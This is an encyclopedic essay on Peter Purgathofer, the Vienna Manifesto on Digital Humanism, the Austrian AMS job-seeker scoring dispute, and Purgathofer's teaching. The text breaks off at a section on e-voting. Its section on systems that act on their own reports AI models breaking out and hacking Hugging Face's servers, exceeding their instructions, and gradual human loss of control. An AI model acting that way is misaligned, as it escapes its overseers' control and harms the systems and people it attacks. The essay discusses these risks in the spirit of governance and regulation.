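# Peter Purgathofer and the Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism

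## Purgathofer, TU Wien and the origin of the manifesto

Peter Purgathofer is a Viennese computer scientist and an associate professor at TU Wien, the city's university of technology. He works in human-computer interaction, on the design of interactive software, and teaches about the effects of computing on society. In May 2019 an international group around Hannes Werthner, then dean of Purgathofer's faculty, issued the Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism. Its eleven principles set out Digital Humanism, the view that people should shape digital technology by human values and rights instead of letting the technology shape them. The Digital Humanism Initiative, a network at TU Wien, grew out of the manifesto and organizes lectures and workshops and issues public statements.

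Purgathofer works in the faculty where the manifesto began, but he is not one of its authors. He regards Digital Humanism as a new name for a subject he had already taught for a long time.

### Purgathofer's career

Purgathofer studied informatics in Vienna. Informatics is the usual European name for computer science, and many people include the social effects of computing in it. He worked on his doctorate from 1991 to 1995 and then spent ten years as an assistant professor, according to *Peter Purgathofer*, a short biography on the website of the European Forum Alpbach, an annual conference in the Tyrol. From 1996 to 2004 he also led a design laboratory together with a commercial firm. Its clients included the Ars Electronica Center, a museum of media art in Linz, and the computing centre of the German savings banks.

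Purgathofer became associate professor for interactive systems in early 2005. His habilitation, the qualification for a professorship in the Austrian system, dealt with the history, theory and practice of design methods, above all for interactive software. According to the CV on his website, he studies what place design should have in software engineering. His research also covers games, and in 2012 he and Fares Kayali founded a laboratory for "positive impact games". His projects include a music game for teenagers from migrant and Austrian families and a navigation aid for people with dementia.

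"Informatics and society", the study of how computing and social life affect each other, is the part of Purgathofer's work that matters most for the manifesto. One of his courses covers conflicts between the two, such as those over copyright, privacy and spam. The field had a name and an organisation well before 2019. In 2007 Purgathofer published a short history of surveillance and spoke at the annual meeting of the "informatics and society" section of the Gesellschaft für Informatik, the German computing society.

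As of July 2026, his faculty profile at TU Wien Informatics still listed him as associate professor, coordinator for data protection and privacy, and curriculum coordinator for the bachelor's in Media Informatics and Visual Computing and the master's in Media and Human-Centered Computing. He says he became media informatics coordinator in 2007, but the Alpbach biography gives 2009. He joined the board of trustees of the European Forum Alpbach in 2016, but his CV is undated, so he may have left since. His prizes include the faculty's award for best teacher in 2018 and a recognition award in 2021 from Ars Docendi, the Austrian state prize for university teaching.

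### How the manifesto arose

The term "digital humanism" had several meanings before anyone in Vienna built an initiative around it. In *Akteure, Instrumente und Themen für eine Digital Humanism Initiative in Wien*, a 2019 study for the City of Vienna, Strassnig, Mayer and colleagues distinguished two main readings. Some writers stress the digital, which increasingly shapes our picture of what a human being is. Posthumanists and transhumanists, who hope to overcome human limits by technical means, take this reading furthest. Other writers stress the humanism, meaning the old ideal of an enlightened and educated life, and want technology to adapt to human culture. In 2013, the cultural historian Milad Doueihi described digital humanism as a fourth type of humanism, after those of the Renaissance, of the European interest in Eastern cultures and of twentieth-century anthropology.

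German-language authors mostly stress the humanism. One example is *Digitaler Humanismus* (2018), a book on ethics in the age of artificial intelligence by the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin and Nathalie Weidenfeld. It appeared the year before the manifesto and has the manifesto's key term as its title. Strassnig and colleagues, however, trace the Vienna idea to many conversations among researchers in the city, and to a wider unease among computer scientists such as Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the Web, and Moshe Vardi of Rice University in Texas. Nida-Rümelin's influence is plausible, but their study documents only a shared vocabulary.

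TU Wien's *Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism* (2019) is plainly humanist. It says that we must "shape technologies in accordance with human values and needs" and describes a "co-evolution" of technology and humankind, in which each changes the other. Purgathofer uses a similar phrase in his CV, where he professes a deep interest in the "co-development of technology and society". Such ideas are common in the field, so the similarity suggests a shared outlook rather than borrowing in either direction.

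The initiative owes much of its organisation to a funder, the Vienna Science and Technology Fund (WWTF). In autumn 2018 the fund discussed the idea with the International Advisory Board of TU Wien's Faculty of Informatics. Vardi, a member of the board, had criticised the effects of digitalisation for years. The board liked the idea and proposed a workshop in Vienna for the following spring.

Vienna's political ambition to become the digital capital of Europe also played a part. Strassnig and colleagues warned that nobody was waiting for another peripheral Silicon Valley. Digital Humanism would give the city a story of its own, which could draw on the Vienna Circle of philosophers of science in the 1920s and 1930s and on the social policy of "Red Vienna". Three of the study's four authors worked for the WWTF, and two of them, Michael Strassnig and Michael Stampfer, also co-wrote the manifesto.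 Their account of its origin is therefore first-hand, but they were also making a case for funding the initiative.

The workshop took place at TU Wien on 4 and 5 April 2019. More than 100 people from universities, government, industry and civil society attended, according to TU Wien's *Summary*. Twelve invited speakers covered the history of information technology, then AI and ethics, and finally possible responses. TU Wien's *Program* includes talks by Vardi on what earlier revolutions in work can teach about the next one, Mirjam de Bruijn of Leiden University on mobile telephony in Africa, and Nikolaus Forgó of the University of Vienna on internet law.

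Werthner was dean of the host faculty and one of five local organisers, along with Julia Neidhardt, Peter Knees, Mete Sertkan and Stephanie Wogowitsch, according to TU Wien's *Support the Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism!* On the second afternoon he chaired the final panel, and afterwards he and Vardi led an hour's discussion of what was then called a "Vienna Declaration on Digital Humanism". The participants finished the text together online over the following weeks, and it is dated May 2019. Vitt's (2019) report on the workshop for the faculty, dated 8 April, already refers to a published manifesto. Either her wording was imprecise or someone revised the report later.

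### What is on record about Purgathofer's part

Purgathofer's name does not appear in the workshop programme. This is only weak evidence that he was not involved, because none of the twelve speakers came from TU Wien. People from the university organised and moderated the workshop instead.

The manifesto lists 32 authors, and Purgathofer is not one of them. Eight are from TU Wien: Werthner, Neidhardt, Knees, Sertkan, Magdalena Ortiz, Hilda Tellioğlu, Christos Tsigkanos and Christopher Frauenberger. All twelve workshop speakers and the moderators are listed, which suggests that people usually became authors by having a visible role at the workshop. Most attendees did not become authors. Purgathofer may have sat in the audience or joined the online discussion, but no published document shows that he did either.

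He is also not among the 24 people whom Strassnig and colleagues interviewed for the city's study, who included Werthner and Florian Cech of TU Wien's Centre for Informatics and Society. Strassnig and colleagues regretted that their interviews had not covered serious games (games with an educational or social purpose), which they thought had many possible connections to Digital Humanism. Serious games were one of Purgathofer's main research subjects at the time.

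His closest personal link to the manifesto is Frauenberger. The two published together on values in computing in 2017 and on the teaching of informatics in 2019. The second article appeared in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the main international society for computing, in the same issue in which Vardi presented the manifesto. The timing is probably a coincidence, but the article and the manifesto raised related concerns and came from two groups in one faculty, with Frauenberger in both.

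It is unclear whether Peter Purgathofer signed the manifesto as a supporter, because TU Wien's *Supporters* page counts 1,269 people but displays only the ten latest names. His employer, TU Wien, and its Faculty of Informatics both signed as institutions, but those signatures don't show his own view. Werner Purgathofer, who signed the initiative's statement on the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, is a different person.

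Introducing himself on his blog, Purgathofer wrote that he had a "modest research background and extensive teaching experience" in a field that "recently has been renamed to »digital humanism«". He added that he and his colleagues used to call it informatics and society. The post is undated, but the posts around it discuss the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, so he probably wrote it that winter or soon after.

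If Purgathofer is right about the renaming, he was practising Digital Humanism long before the manifesto, which mainly gave an existing subject a new name. But the two are not quite the same. Informatics and society is a field of research and teaching, and people who work in it can disagree about what governments should do. The Vienna Manifesto takes political positions, for example by calling for regulators to act against technology monopolies. The blog post is therefore good evidence that Purgathofer sees his teaching as part of the same tradition, but weak evidence that he supports the manifesto's demands and no evidence that he works for the initiative.

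TU Wien Informatics lists Purgathofer's courses, publications, talks and supervised theses up to 2026, and none of the titles contains the words "digital humanism". The list omits committee work, so it could easily miss a link. Some of the theses are close to the manifesto's concerns, including studies of how Austrian websites track their visitors (2016), how to design online products that comply with European privacy law (2019) and where the data of readers of Austrian news sites goes (2020). No record has been found of a lecture, panel or course that he gave under the initiative's name, though that does not prove there was none.

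### The initiative by 2026

Werthner has since retired, and the initiative has grown well beyond his faculty. Strassnig and colleagues had recommended a research funding programme, a curated programme of events and a publicity campaign. The funding soon followed, and the projects in WWTF's *Digital Humanism* date from rounds in 2020 and 2023. In 2022, the fund also ran a call to bring the principles of Digital Humanism into the strategies of Viennese companies and research organisations.

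The lecture series brings in speakers from outside computer science. In early 2024 TU Wien hosted the economist Daron Acemoğlu on whether AI can be "pro-human", Henry Farrell on America's "underground empire" and the economic security state, and Thomas Lohninger on Europe's plans for digital identity. Lohninger had been interviewed for the city's study in 2019. In September 2024 the initiative celebrated the manifesto's fifth anniversary with a public event at the university.

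In 2023, UNESCO established a Chair on Digital Humanism at TU Wien that runs until 2027. Knees holds the chair and Neidhardt is co-chair; both were among the local organisers in 2019. The chair's aims include new curricula and the use of interdisciplinary methods in the university's technical courses, according to TU Wien's *UNESCO Awards Chair on Digital Humanism*. Purgathofer's work overlaps with these aims, since he coordinates two degree programmes in the same faculty, but there is no record of whether he works with Knees and Neidhardt in this area.

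In October 2024, TU Wien, the University of Vienna and WU Vienna, the city's university of economics and business, launched a joint doctoral college on digital humanism. Researchers from nine faculties or departments take part, as the University of Vienna's *New Doctoral College on Digital Humanism* (2024) reports, and the WWTF funds it. There was also a conference in 2025, and the Austrian Academy of Sciences hosted another, "Orientation in turbulent times", from 24 to 26 June 2026.

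On 25 June, during that conference, WU Vienna's *Center for Digital Humanism Vienna founded* (2026) announced the largest step so far. The same three universities, including TU Wien, where the manifesto began, would set up a joint limited company with Central European University on 1 July, and the new centre would begin work in the autumn. The City of Vienna and the federal science ministry support it, according to TU Wien Informatics' *Digital Humanism*, and the plans include workshops, talks and cultural events for people outside the universities.

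## What the manifesto demands, and the objections to it

The Vienna Manifesto opens with Tim Berners-Lee's statement that "The system is failing" and a list of worries: monopolies on the Web, extremism on social media, filter bubbles, lost privacy and digital surveillance. Werthner and his co-authors argue that people shaped the technology they have and could shape it differently, not that they need less of it.

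According to the manifesto's English text on TU Wien's website, digital technologies "do not emerge from nowhere". The people who build a system make choices, some deliberate and some not, so the finished product carries values, economic interests and assumptions about how the world is or should be. Laws carry these too, but parliaments debate laws and anyone can read them, whereas many of the choices in software stay hidden in programs that the people affected never see. Letting technology take its course is therefore also a choice, because it leaves these decisions to whoever wrote or paid for the program. The manifesto calls for bringing them into the open through policy-making that involves researchers, companies, politicians and the wider public.

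The manifesto's demands depend on people being able to steer technology. Edward Lee of the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the manifesto, has argued that technology evolves and that no engineer, organisation or society fully controls the process. Erich Prem, a philosopher at the University of Vienna who takes part in the movement's debates, sees no contradiction. In *Principles of digital humanism* (2024), he borrows Lee's own comparison with nature and points out that people don't control nature either, but they farm and breed animals. The analogy supports partial control, which is enough for the manifesto's demands.

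### The eleven principles

Two of the principles concern democracy and basic rights. One is that designers should make digital technologies that promote democracy and inclusion, which will take special efforts against existing inequalities. The other is that everyone in the field should put privacy and freedom of speech at the centre of their work. The German text, Werthner's *Wiener Manifest für Digitalen Humanismus* (2019), is more specific and calls for changes to social media and online platforms so that they better protect free expression and privacy. The journal *Medienimpulse* reprinted it with light edits in 2026.

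Two more demands concern the state. Governments should make effective rules, after a broad public debate, to secure accurate predictions, fairness, accountability and transparency in software. Regulators should also act against technology monopolies, because these concentrate market power and stifle innovation. The manifesto includes the sentence "Governments should not leave all decisions to markets", but its stated aim is to make markets competitive again, which may not be enough. Prem cites Philipp Staab's proposal to regard companies such as Amazon and Apple as owners of markets instead of monopolists within them. These companies decide who may sell in their stores, on what terms and at what commission, and more competition among the sellers would not reduce that power.

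One principle reserves decisions that affect human rights for human beings. The remaining six, more than half the list, set out duties for people who produce or pass on knowledge:

- Computer scientists must work with the social sciences and humanities.
- Universities have a special responsibility as places of critical thought.
- Researchers in universities and companies must engage openly with the public and reflect on their methods, while defending the freedom of science.
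- Practitioners share responsibility for the effects of what they build and must understand that "no technology is neutral".
- New curricula should combine engineering with the humanities and social sciences.
- Schools should teach informatics and its social effects as early as possible.

Most of the manifesto's authors were academics, so these six duties fall largely on them and their colleagues. The duties are also the easiest to act on, since a university can change a curriculum without waiting for a parliament to pass a law.

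### Testing the rule on human decisions

The principle most relevant to AI is that humans must continue to make, and answer for, every decision that could affect individual or collective human rights. Automated decision-making, the use of software to make or prepare decisions about people, "should only support human decision making, not replace it".

Austria already had a test case when the workshop met in 2019. In October 2018, the Public Employment Service (AMS) announced a system that would score job seekers by their chances of finding work. The AMS wanted to spend its limited budget on the people it expected support to help most.

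*Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020) reconstructed how the system formed its groups. Two of its five authors, Cech and Fabian Fischer, worked in Purgathofer's faculty. The system made two predictions for each person. Those with at least a 66% chance of 90 or more days of unsubsidised work within the next seven months went into a high-chance group. Those with at most a 25% chance of 180 or more days of such work within two years went into a low-chance group. Everyone else went into a middle group. The service planned to concentrate expensive training on the middle group, reasoning that people with high chances would find work anyway and people with low chances would gain little.

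The predictions came from logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds or subtracts an amount for each of a person's characteristics and converts the total into a probability. The characteristics were gender, age group, citizenship, education, health, care duties, occupation, earlier career and the state of the regional labour market. In the one model that the developers published as an illustration, being a woman subtracted 0.14 from the total, which by itself would lower a 50% chance to about 46.5%. Care duties counted only for women, because the service had found that they hardly affected men's chances.

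The service defended this as a picture of the labour market's "harsh reality". Allhutter and colleagues replied that reflecting discrimination accurately can prolong it. If employers have passed over a group in the past, its members score lower and more of them end up with less support. They then do worse, and the next round of data confirms the low score. The researchers also pointed out that nearly all the variables described the job seeker, which made unemployment look like a result of job seekers' own characteristics. The law also allowed the service to collect data on how employers recruit and hire, but the service did not use it for the score.

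The AMS also picked the time spans without publishing a reason, and it set the cut-offs so that errors would collect in the middle group, where a mistake harms the job seeker least. The developers reported precision of 80 to 84% for the high-chance group and 81 to 91% for the low-chance group. Precision is the share of people in a group who belong there. At 85%, 15 of every 100 people in the low-chance group would be there by mistake. Precision doesn't measure how many people the system wrongly left out of a group.

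These are good examples of the hidden choices that worried the people who wrote the manifesto. However, Allhutter and colleagues worked from official documents, before the planned national launch, and did not interview staff or job seekers. They could therefore show what the designers had built into the system, but not what happened when advisers used it.

What happened there matters because the AMS always insisted that its advisers had the final word and that the score was only a "second opinion". There are reasons to doubt that this would have left the decision to the advisers. Austria's data protection authority cited expert reports that people tend to adopt a computer's recommendation without using their own discretion. The AMS claimed that advisers judged clients' chances more pessimistically than the software did, which gives an adviser who disagrees with the score a reason to distrust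 their own view. The ministry responsible also hoped to save staff and money, and an adviser with less time per client has less chance to form an independent opinion.

But people do not always follow the machine. *Statistical Profiling as a Targeting Tool* (Eppel, Huemer and colleagues, 2025) cites a large field experiment in Swiss employment offices where access to a statistical support system did not significantly change what caseworkers did. The researchers who ran it concluded that caseworkers would need strong incentives or coercion to comply. Whether a human really decides seems to depend on the office, the incentives and the training, so we can learn little about it from the formal rule alone.

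The Austrian courts spent five years on this question. The data protection authority banned the system in August 2020, before the national launch planned for January 2021. The Federal Administrative Court sided with the AMS that December, but a higher court overturned its judgment in December 2023. Earlier that month, the European Court of Justice had ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, that producing a score can itself count as a prohibited automated decision if the score plays a decisive part in what others do, even when a human formally decides.

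In the latest ruling in the case, on 1 September 2025, the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the AMS. It found that the system did not breach the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, because advisers had real authority. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* lists the court's reasons. Advisers interviewed every client in person first. Their training told them to consider things the score left out, such as motivation, debts and housing. They could and sometimes had to correct the score, the software could not overwrite their corrections, and offices watched for advisers who routinely accepted it. The court saw no sign that staff would still treat the score as decisive. These reasons mostly concern rules and controls, and a count of how often advisers in the pilot changed the score would be better evidence of their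 authority.

The court did not allow an ordinary appeal, though the authority could still try an extraordinary one. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) describes the ruling as support for the system's continued use. But according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, the AMS had to delete the data and almost everything it had developed, worth about 2.5 million euros, in autumn 2020. Its head, Johannes Kopf, said he would not revive the project and that today one would probably use AI instead of regression.

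The court's test is close to the manifesto's, and on the court's findings the AMS passed both, but both tests miss much of what was wrong. An adviser could move a client to another group but could not change what each group received. Someone had decided that expensive specialised training would be wasted on people in the low-chance group. PPC Land reports that this training was all they lost, and that they kept access to 90 to 95% of support measures.

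That decision rested on an untested assumption that turned out to be doubtful. Eppel and colleagues, at the Austrian Institute of Economic Research, worked out how the system would have classified people unemployed between 2014 and 2017 and estimated how much four kinds of programme had helped each group. Wage subsidies and publicly funded jobs helped people with low chances more than people with medium chances. Results for training were mixed, and only courses by external providers promised some gain from the planned shift of money to the middle group. The shift would therefore have taken money from many of the people it helped most. A human at the end of the process doesn't catch a mistake like this. Publishing the design and testing it beforehand might, which falls under the manifesto's demand for transparency and public debate rather than its rule on human decisions.

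### From principles to political demands

The movement applied its principles to the EU AI Act in late 2023, when negotiations over the bill had reached their last stage. In its *Public Statement on the EU AI Act* (2023), the Digital Humanism Initiative warned that some member states wanted to make the rules for foundation models unenforceable. Foundation models are the large general-purpose systems on which companies build products such as chatbots. The signatories argued that without enforceable rules, a few powerful companies would regulate themselves, and that self-regulation would fail for the same reasons it had failed with social media. They backed the version of the act that the European Commission had proposed and the European Parliament supported.

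The statement turned two general principles, effective rules and no blind trust in markets, into a position that negotiators could accept or reject. When the EU institutions reached agreement in December 2023, the initiative called it a success and credited civil society, including itself, with offsetting corporate lobbying. It is not known how much the statement contributed.

The initiative's next comment, in early 2024, was more critical. The agreed text let an independent administrative authority, instead of a court, approve real-time remote biometric identification, such as live face recognition in public places. The initiative objected that even a formally independent agency might give in to pressure from its government, and the act left enforcement to national agencies in countries with uneven records. The manifesto's rule on human decisions would not have helped here, because officials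 and judges are both human. The initiative was now asking *which* human decides and who can put pressure on them, which is a better question. It still accepted the act, using a quotation supplied by Vardi in which Benjamin Franklin consents to the US Constitution because he expects no better.

The published supporters of the statement include Knees, Neidhardt and Vardi but not Peter Purgathofer, though his absence doesn't show that he disagreed with it.

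### Principles that conflict

The manifesto is open to a common complaint about lists of principles, that nobody could object to them and that they give no help when two principles conflict. Its English text calls for both accurate predictions and fairness, but these can conflict. Leaving gender or health out of the employment service's score, for example, might make it fairer to disadvantaged groups but less accurate. The German text mentions fairness but not accuracy, without explaining the difference. The manifesto also puts privacy and freedom of speech in a single principle, although they conflict when someone publishes facts about another person.

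The rule on human decisions has a similar problem of scope. Taken literally, it covers any decision with the *potential* to affect human rights. Removing a post affects freedom of speech, but no platform could have people review every post. Either the rule forbids automatic filtering or it needs an exception that the manifesto does not include.

Prem, who supports the movement, concedes part of this. He writes that Digital Humanism cannot yet guide the building of IT systems and offers few technological alternatives. He also observes that companies have begun to embrace the idea while reinterpreting it. They like user-friendly interfaces and inclusivity but find it harder to accept limits on their own power, a selective reading that vague principles make easy.

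He defends the manifesto's breadth by arguing that the problems are connected. Cheap hardware made online platforms possible, the platforms collected personal data, the data made it possible to predict people's behaviour, and the predictions made a few companies very powerful. Someone who works only on privacy, or only on AI ethics, addresses only one part of this chain. One can add that constitutions also list rights that conflict and leave parliaments and courts to weigh them. The manifesto describes itself as a call "to deliberate and to act" and advocates settling the rules through public debate.

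That is a fair answer for a political text, but the manifesto also addresses engineers, and the answer is less useful to an engineer who has to choose a cut-off on a deadline.

### Whose humanism?

Other critics object to the word "humanism". Prem summarises a long tradition of criticism, which holds that humanists claimed to speak for humankind but usually had the educated white European man in mind, and that they ignored animals and the environment. If "human values" are to guide technology, someone has to specify whose values they are.

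Prem responds by giving up the old ideal. He classes Digital Humanism as a "critical post-humanism", meaning a humanism revised to take account of these objections, and rejects the better-known post-humanist idea that a super-AI will make people obsolete. He points to the movement's attention to colonialism, to how badly the online world represents women, and to the environmental costs of computing. He prefers the Latin *humanitas*, in the sense of kindness and care, to the search for a human essence. This is a plausible description of where the debate has gone, but the manifesto itself is more traditional. It calls for "enlightenment and humanism" without any such qualification and mentions ecology only in passing.

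Prem admits that a paradox remains. Computer science tends to model everything, including living beings, as computation, while Digital Humanism aims to keep people and machines clearly apart. Sutanto (2021), in *Kritische Anmerkungen zum Digitalen Humanismus*, thinks this is the wrong distinction to defend. He criticizes Alexander Schmölz, who had responded to the manifesto by looking for what people have and machines lack. Sutanto argues that this approach has to give up another supposedly human trait each time machines learn something new, and that once logical thinking is assigned to machines, one might as well leave politics and science to them. He would instead ask what people need to live well, such as freedom, community, recognition and play, whether or not a machine could have the same traits. On this view, the job-seeker score harms people in the lowest group by closing off opportunities,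 and better predictions would not prevent that.

Sutanto's version is easier to defend, and it has become more attractive since. In a lecture at TU Wien in October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, stressed how similar AI systems and people are and did not rule out that chatbots have subjective experiences. If he is right, a humanism based on the difference between people and machines is hard to defend, while one based on human needs can stay much the same, though it may have to consider the needs of machines as well.

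In *Klaus Fuchs-Kittowskis Radikaler Digitaler Humanismus*, Christian Fuchs (2026), a media scholar at Paderborn University, bases a political argument on Karl Marx's idea of alienation, in which people produce the conditions of their lives but have no control over them. He finds alienation in the economy as exploitation, in politics as domination and in culture as a lack of recognition. He wants to extend democracy from the state to the whole of society, including the economy. Fuchs presents this as one form of Digital Humanism, not as an attack on the manifesto, but he differs from it on technology companies. Under the manifesto's proposals, regulators would restore competition between them, whereas Fuchs wants people to run the economy collectively.

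The manifesto could be defended on the grounds that a text for more than a thousand signatories has to leave this open. Prem counts liberal, social democratic, conservative and occasionally mildly Marxist positions in the movement and describes it as standing above party lines. An appeal to "human values" therefore does very little to resolve disagreements among supporters about property or the market. Supporters do share a commitment to human rights, which are at least backed by treaties and courts.

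### Systems that act on their own

The Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism was written in 2019 with scoring, ranking and recommendation software in mind. It does not mention AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps without asking a person each time, and neither does the version reprinted in 2026.

At a press briefing on 6 October 2026, Stefan Szeider of TU Wien described two ways of losing control of AI, as reported in News.at's *KI-Kontrollverlust schreitet durch rasante Entwicklung rasch voran* (2026). In the first, AI systems break out and hack other companies' servers, as OpenAI's models had done to the AI platform Hugging Face in July. In the second, people hand over control themselves, until "the machine decides and the human only signs". They let an AI summarise and draft, intending to check the results, but after a while they just accept them. They give it access to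 their mail and chats so that it can help more, and once it has ordered a few pizzas correctly, they trust it with bigger things.

Johanna Pirker, who works at the technical universities of Munich and Graz, was more cautious. She saw no catastrophic loss of control yet and said people with bad intentions were behind most attacks. But she agreed that development was moving too fast for serious studies of the risks.

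Hinton went further in his TU Wien lecture and at a press event, which News.at's *Nobelpreisträger Hinton* (2026) covered. He puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%, a figure meant to convey that the danger is real, not to measure it. He wants an authority that can keep dangerous chatbots off the market, as regulators do with unsafe medicines, and an international network of AI safety institutes. He also wants developers to put as much effort into making AI kind as into making it clever, so that it cares more about people's welfare than about its other goals.

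Defenders of the manifesto can argue that its rule already covers a gradual handover of control. An employment office that let an agent assign clients to programmes while an adviser clicked "approve" would break the rule, however advanced the agent. But the rule is hard to enforce when nobody ever decides to hand over control. The Austrian case shows how much effort it takes to keep an adviser's judgment independent of a single score, and agents make many small decisions, most of them out of sight.

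The rule does not cover systems that exceed their instructions. It limits what people may delegate, and nobody had delegated the attack on Hugging Face. Preventing such cases takes technical work on control and binding duties for developers. The initiative's 2023 position on foundation models points in that direction, and Hinton's licensing authority would fit easily among the manifesto's demands for regulation. His hope of raising kind machines is harder to reconcile with the manifesto, because it relies on the AI's character where the manifesto relies on human control.

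## Purgathofer on values in software, teaching and electronic voting

In 2006, more than a decade before the manifesto, Purgathofer argued in the journal *Poiesis & Praxis* that informatics has to become a design discipline to solve the problems of interaction design. Interaction design is the work of deciding how people and programs respond to each other.

### Software as design

The 2006 article is mainly about method. Software engineers had long hoped to turn development into a fixed sequence of writing down the requirements, deriving a specification and then programming it. Purgathofer argued from the history of design that design cannot be forced into such a sequence. In the 1960s, theorists such as the architect Christopher Alexander tried to give designers a formal procedure. Alexander listed everything that a building or village had to do, worked out which requirements affected each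 other, and solved them group by group. By 1971 he had disowned the approach. According to Purgathofer, both practitioners and theorists gave up on such procedures, so informatics would be repeating an experiment that had already failed.

Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber described the underlying difficulty in a 1973 paper on problems they called "wicked". Nobody can fully state such a problem in advance, because each attempt to solve it changes what people think the problem is. Its solutions can be judged better or worse, but not true or false. A programmer can check a sorting routine against the definition of a sorted list, but a good news feed has no such definition. It could show the latest posts first, or the most popular, or those from close friends, and each order suits some people better than others.

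When several solutions would meet the requirements, whoever picks one is morally responsible for the choice and can't blame the requirements. Rittel and Webber drew this conclusion for town planners, whom they held liable for what their plans do to people. Purgathofer's proposal in 2006 was milder. He wanted informatics to start debating interactive products, much as architects have a culture of criticising each other's buildings. By 2017 he was speaking of responsibility directly, and announced a keynote in Graz on "the values of UX" (user experience) as a talk about designers' responsibilities, with "algorithms as the newest material".

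The argument is strongest for software that people use directly. The makers of a pacemaker still need an exact specification and a strict process for checking the program against it. Designers' power to decide is also easy to overstate. Most designers work for companies whose managers set the goals, and a theory of designers' responsibility could excuse those managers from blame. This is less of a problem for the manifesto because it makes demands on governments and regulators as well as practitioners.

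### An introductory course on ways of thinking

Purgathofer later brought this view of design into the first semester at TU Wien. In *Ways of Thinking in Informatics*, Frauenberger and Purgathofer (2019) describe a compulsory course that they developed over a year and first taught in full in the winter semester of 2017. They observe that computer scientists now often face wicked problems, while their training still prepares them for well-defined ones. They write that technologists "can no longer pretend they only solve tech problems".

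The usual remedy is a course on ethics or on the history of computing. The main American curriculum guidelines had called for such content since 1991, but a survey cited by Frauenberger and Purgathofer found that most universities taught it narrowly, late and separately from other subjects. Both object to teaching it separately. They consider computer science "inherently social", so they teach cryptography and complexity theory alongside privacy, biased algorithms and the role of women in early programming.

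An introductory course at Berkeley inspired them, but it centred on computational thinking, which they considered only part of the picture. They chose ten ways of thinking instead:

- Pre-scientific thinking: students look at alchemy, whose practitioners worked in secret, and compare it with academic patents and privately funded research today.
- Scientific thinking: the examples run from Galileo's experiments to Fitts' law, which predicts how long it takes to point at a target. Students also learn how a researcher's philosophical position affects the questions they can ask.
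- Mathematical thinking covers abstraction, recursion and the difference between a proof and mere evidence, and also what gets lost when someone turns a messy problem into a formula.
- Computational thinking deals with problems that only computers make manageable, such as sequencing the human genome. In a live coding session, students see from a short program why it pays to switch doors in the Monty Hall problem, a well-known puzzle about a game show.
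- Design thinking presents problems that people define and solve at the same time, much as in the 2006 article.
- Creative thinking is about what helps and hinders new ideas. One hindrance is the engineer's pride in quickly seeing that something won't work.
- Critical thinking begins with students' own biases and fallacies and moves on to algorithms and data that people wrongly take to be objective.
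- Economic thinking was the thinnest chapter in the first year and dealt only with start-up culture and its vocabulary.
- Responsible thinking introduces ethics based on virtue, on duty and on consequences. Students apply all three to a controversial experiment on social media users and see how the verdict changes.
- Criminal thinking: students look at software as an attacker would, to learn why security and privacy have to be part of a design from the start.

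The authors don't rank these and say that other teachers might divide the subject differently. Design was one of the harder chapters for students to accept. They admired well-designed products, but the idea of wicked problems calls into question the problem-solving that an engineering degree is supposed to teach.

The teachers also held a weekly "best and worst of informatics" slot to discuss current news using the ways of thinking covered so far. For most chapters, students chose among several exercises, such as interviewing someone, designing an infographic or sketching a user interface. They reviewed each other's work without knowing whose it was. The exercises and the quality of the reviews made up 65% of the grade. The rest came from a group project on a speculative video about technology. Each of the three or four members analysed the video using a different way of thinking. The group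 then wrote a joint paper on where the perspectives agreed and clashed, and discussed it with a tutor.

The format is ambitious for a class this size. The article puts the first cohort at over 800 students in one place and over 960 in another, and reports that 193 of 845 students (23%) failed. All of them had dropped out before finishing the exercises, so the pass rate measures how many students kept going and is little evidence of how well they learned to think.

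Frauenberger and Purgathofer call the experiment a success because feedback was largely positive. But few students answered the formal course survey, so the two relied on conversations in class and on reflections students wrote for the final assignment. Students have a reason to be kind in work they hand in to their teachers, and those who had dropped out probably never wrote a reflection. The most convincing quotation comes from a student who at first "could not figure out" what the course had taught and saw its value only near the end.

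None of this shows how graduates behave at work. The longer-term effect "remains to be seen", according to the article. To find out, someone would have to compare the 2017 cohort with earlier ones several years on, perhaps by asking graduates whether they had ever objected to a feature or refused to build it. Even then, it would be hard to separate the effect of the course from that of the growing public criticism of technology companies in the same years. The article does show that two teachers can get several hundred beginners to discuss values without treating the subject as optional.

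The course has since spread beyond TU Wien. A free online version in German, Purgathofer's *Ways of Thinking in Informatics* (2023), has nine units and had attracted about 1,600 participants at one count. TU Wien's *MOOC “Denkweisen der Informatik”* no longer lists separate units on pre-scientific and economic thinking but adds one on policy thinking, which brings the course closer to the manifesto's concern with government. Purgathofer has also become blunter about computational thinking. In the abstract of *Ways of Thinking in Informatics* (2024), a talk to teacher trainers, he calls it one of the "educational buzzterms" and doubts that it is the core of the field.

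The course put into practice much of the manifesto's later call for universities to combine engineering with the humanities and social sciences. It began a year and a half before the Vienna workshop, so the manifesto cannot have inspired it. The course may have influenced the manifesto, because Frauenberger co-wrote both the manifesto and the 2019 article about the course, but nothing documents this. The article, whose authors had helped to organise a workshop on values in computing, presents the course as a response to the Denver Manifesto, which came out of that workshop. It does not mention the Vienna Manifesto, which is unsurprising because the two texts appeared only weeks apart.

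The manifesto also rejects the idea of neutral technology, and Frauenberger and Purgathofer similarly write that data and algorithms "usually embed and exacerbate bias". This is a parallel, and the view is common in human-computer interaction. The two texts differ slightly on cooperation between disciplines. The manifesto calls for computer scientists to work with people from other fields, whereas in the course Frauenberger and Purgathofer describe, computer scientists teach the philosophy themselves.

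### Opposition to electronic voting

In most of his teaching, Purgathofer wants people to look at technology from several sides, but he has a fixed position on electronic voting. On his website he refers to "my strict opposition against e-voting" but gives no reasons. The reasons on record are second-hand and come from a dispute over student elections.

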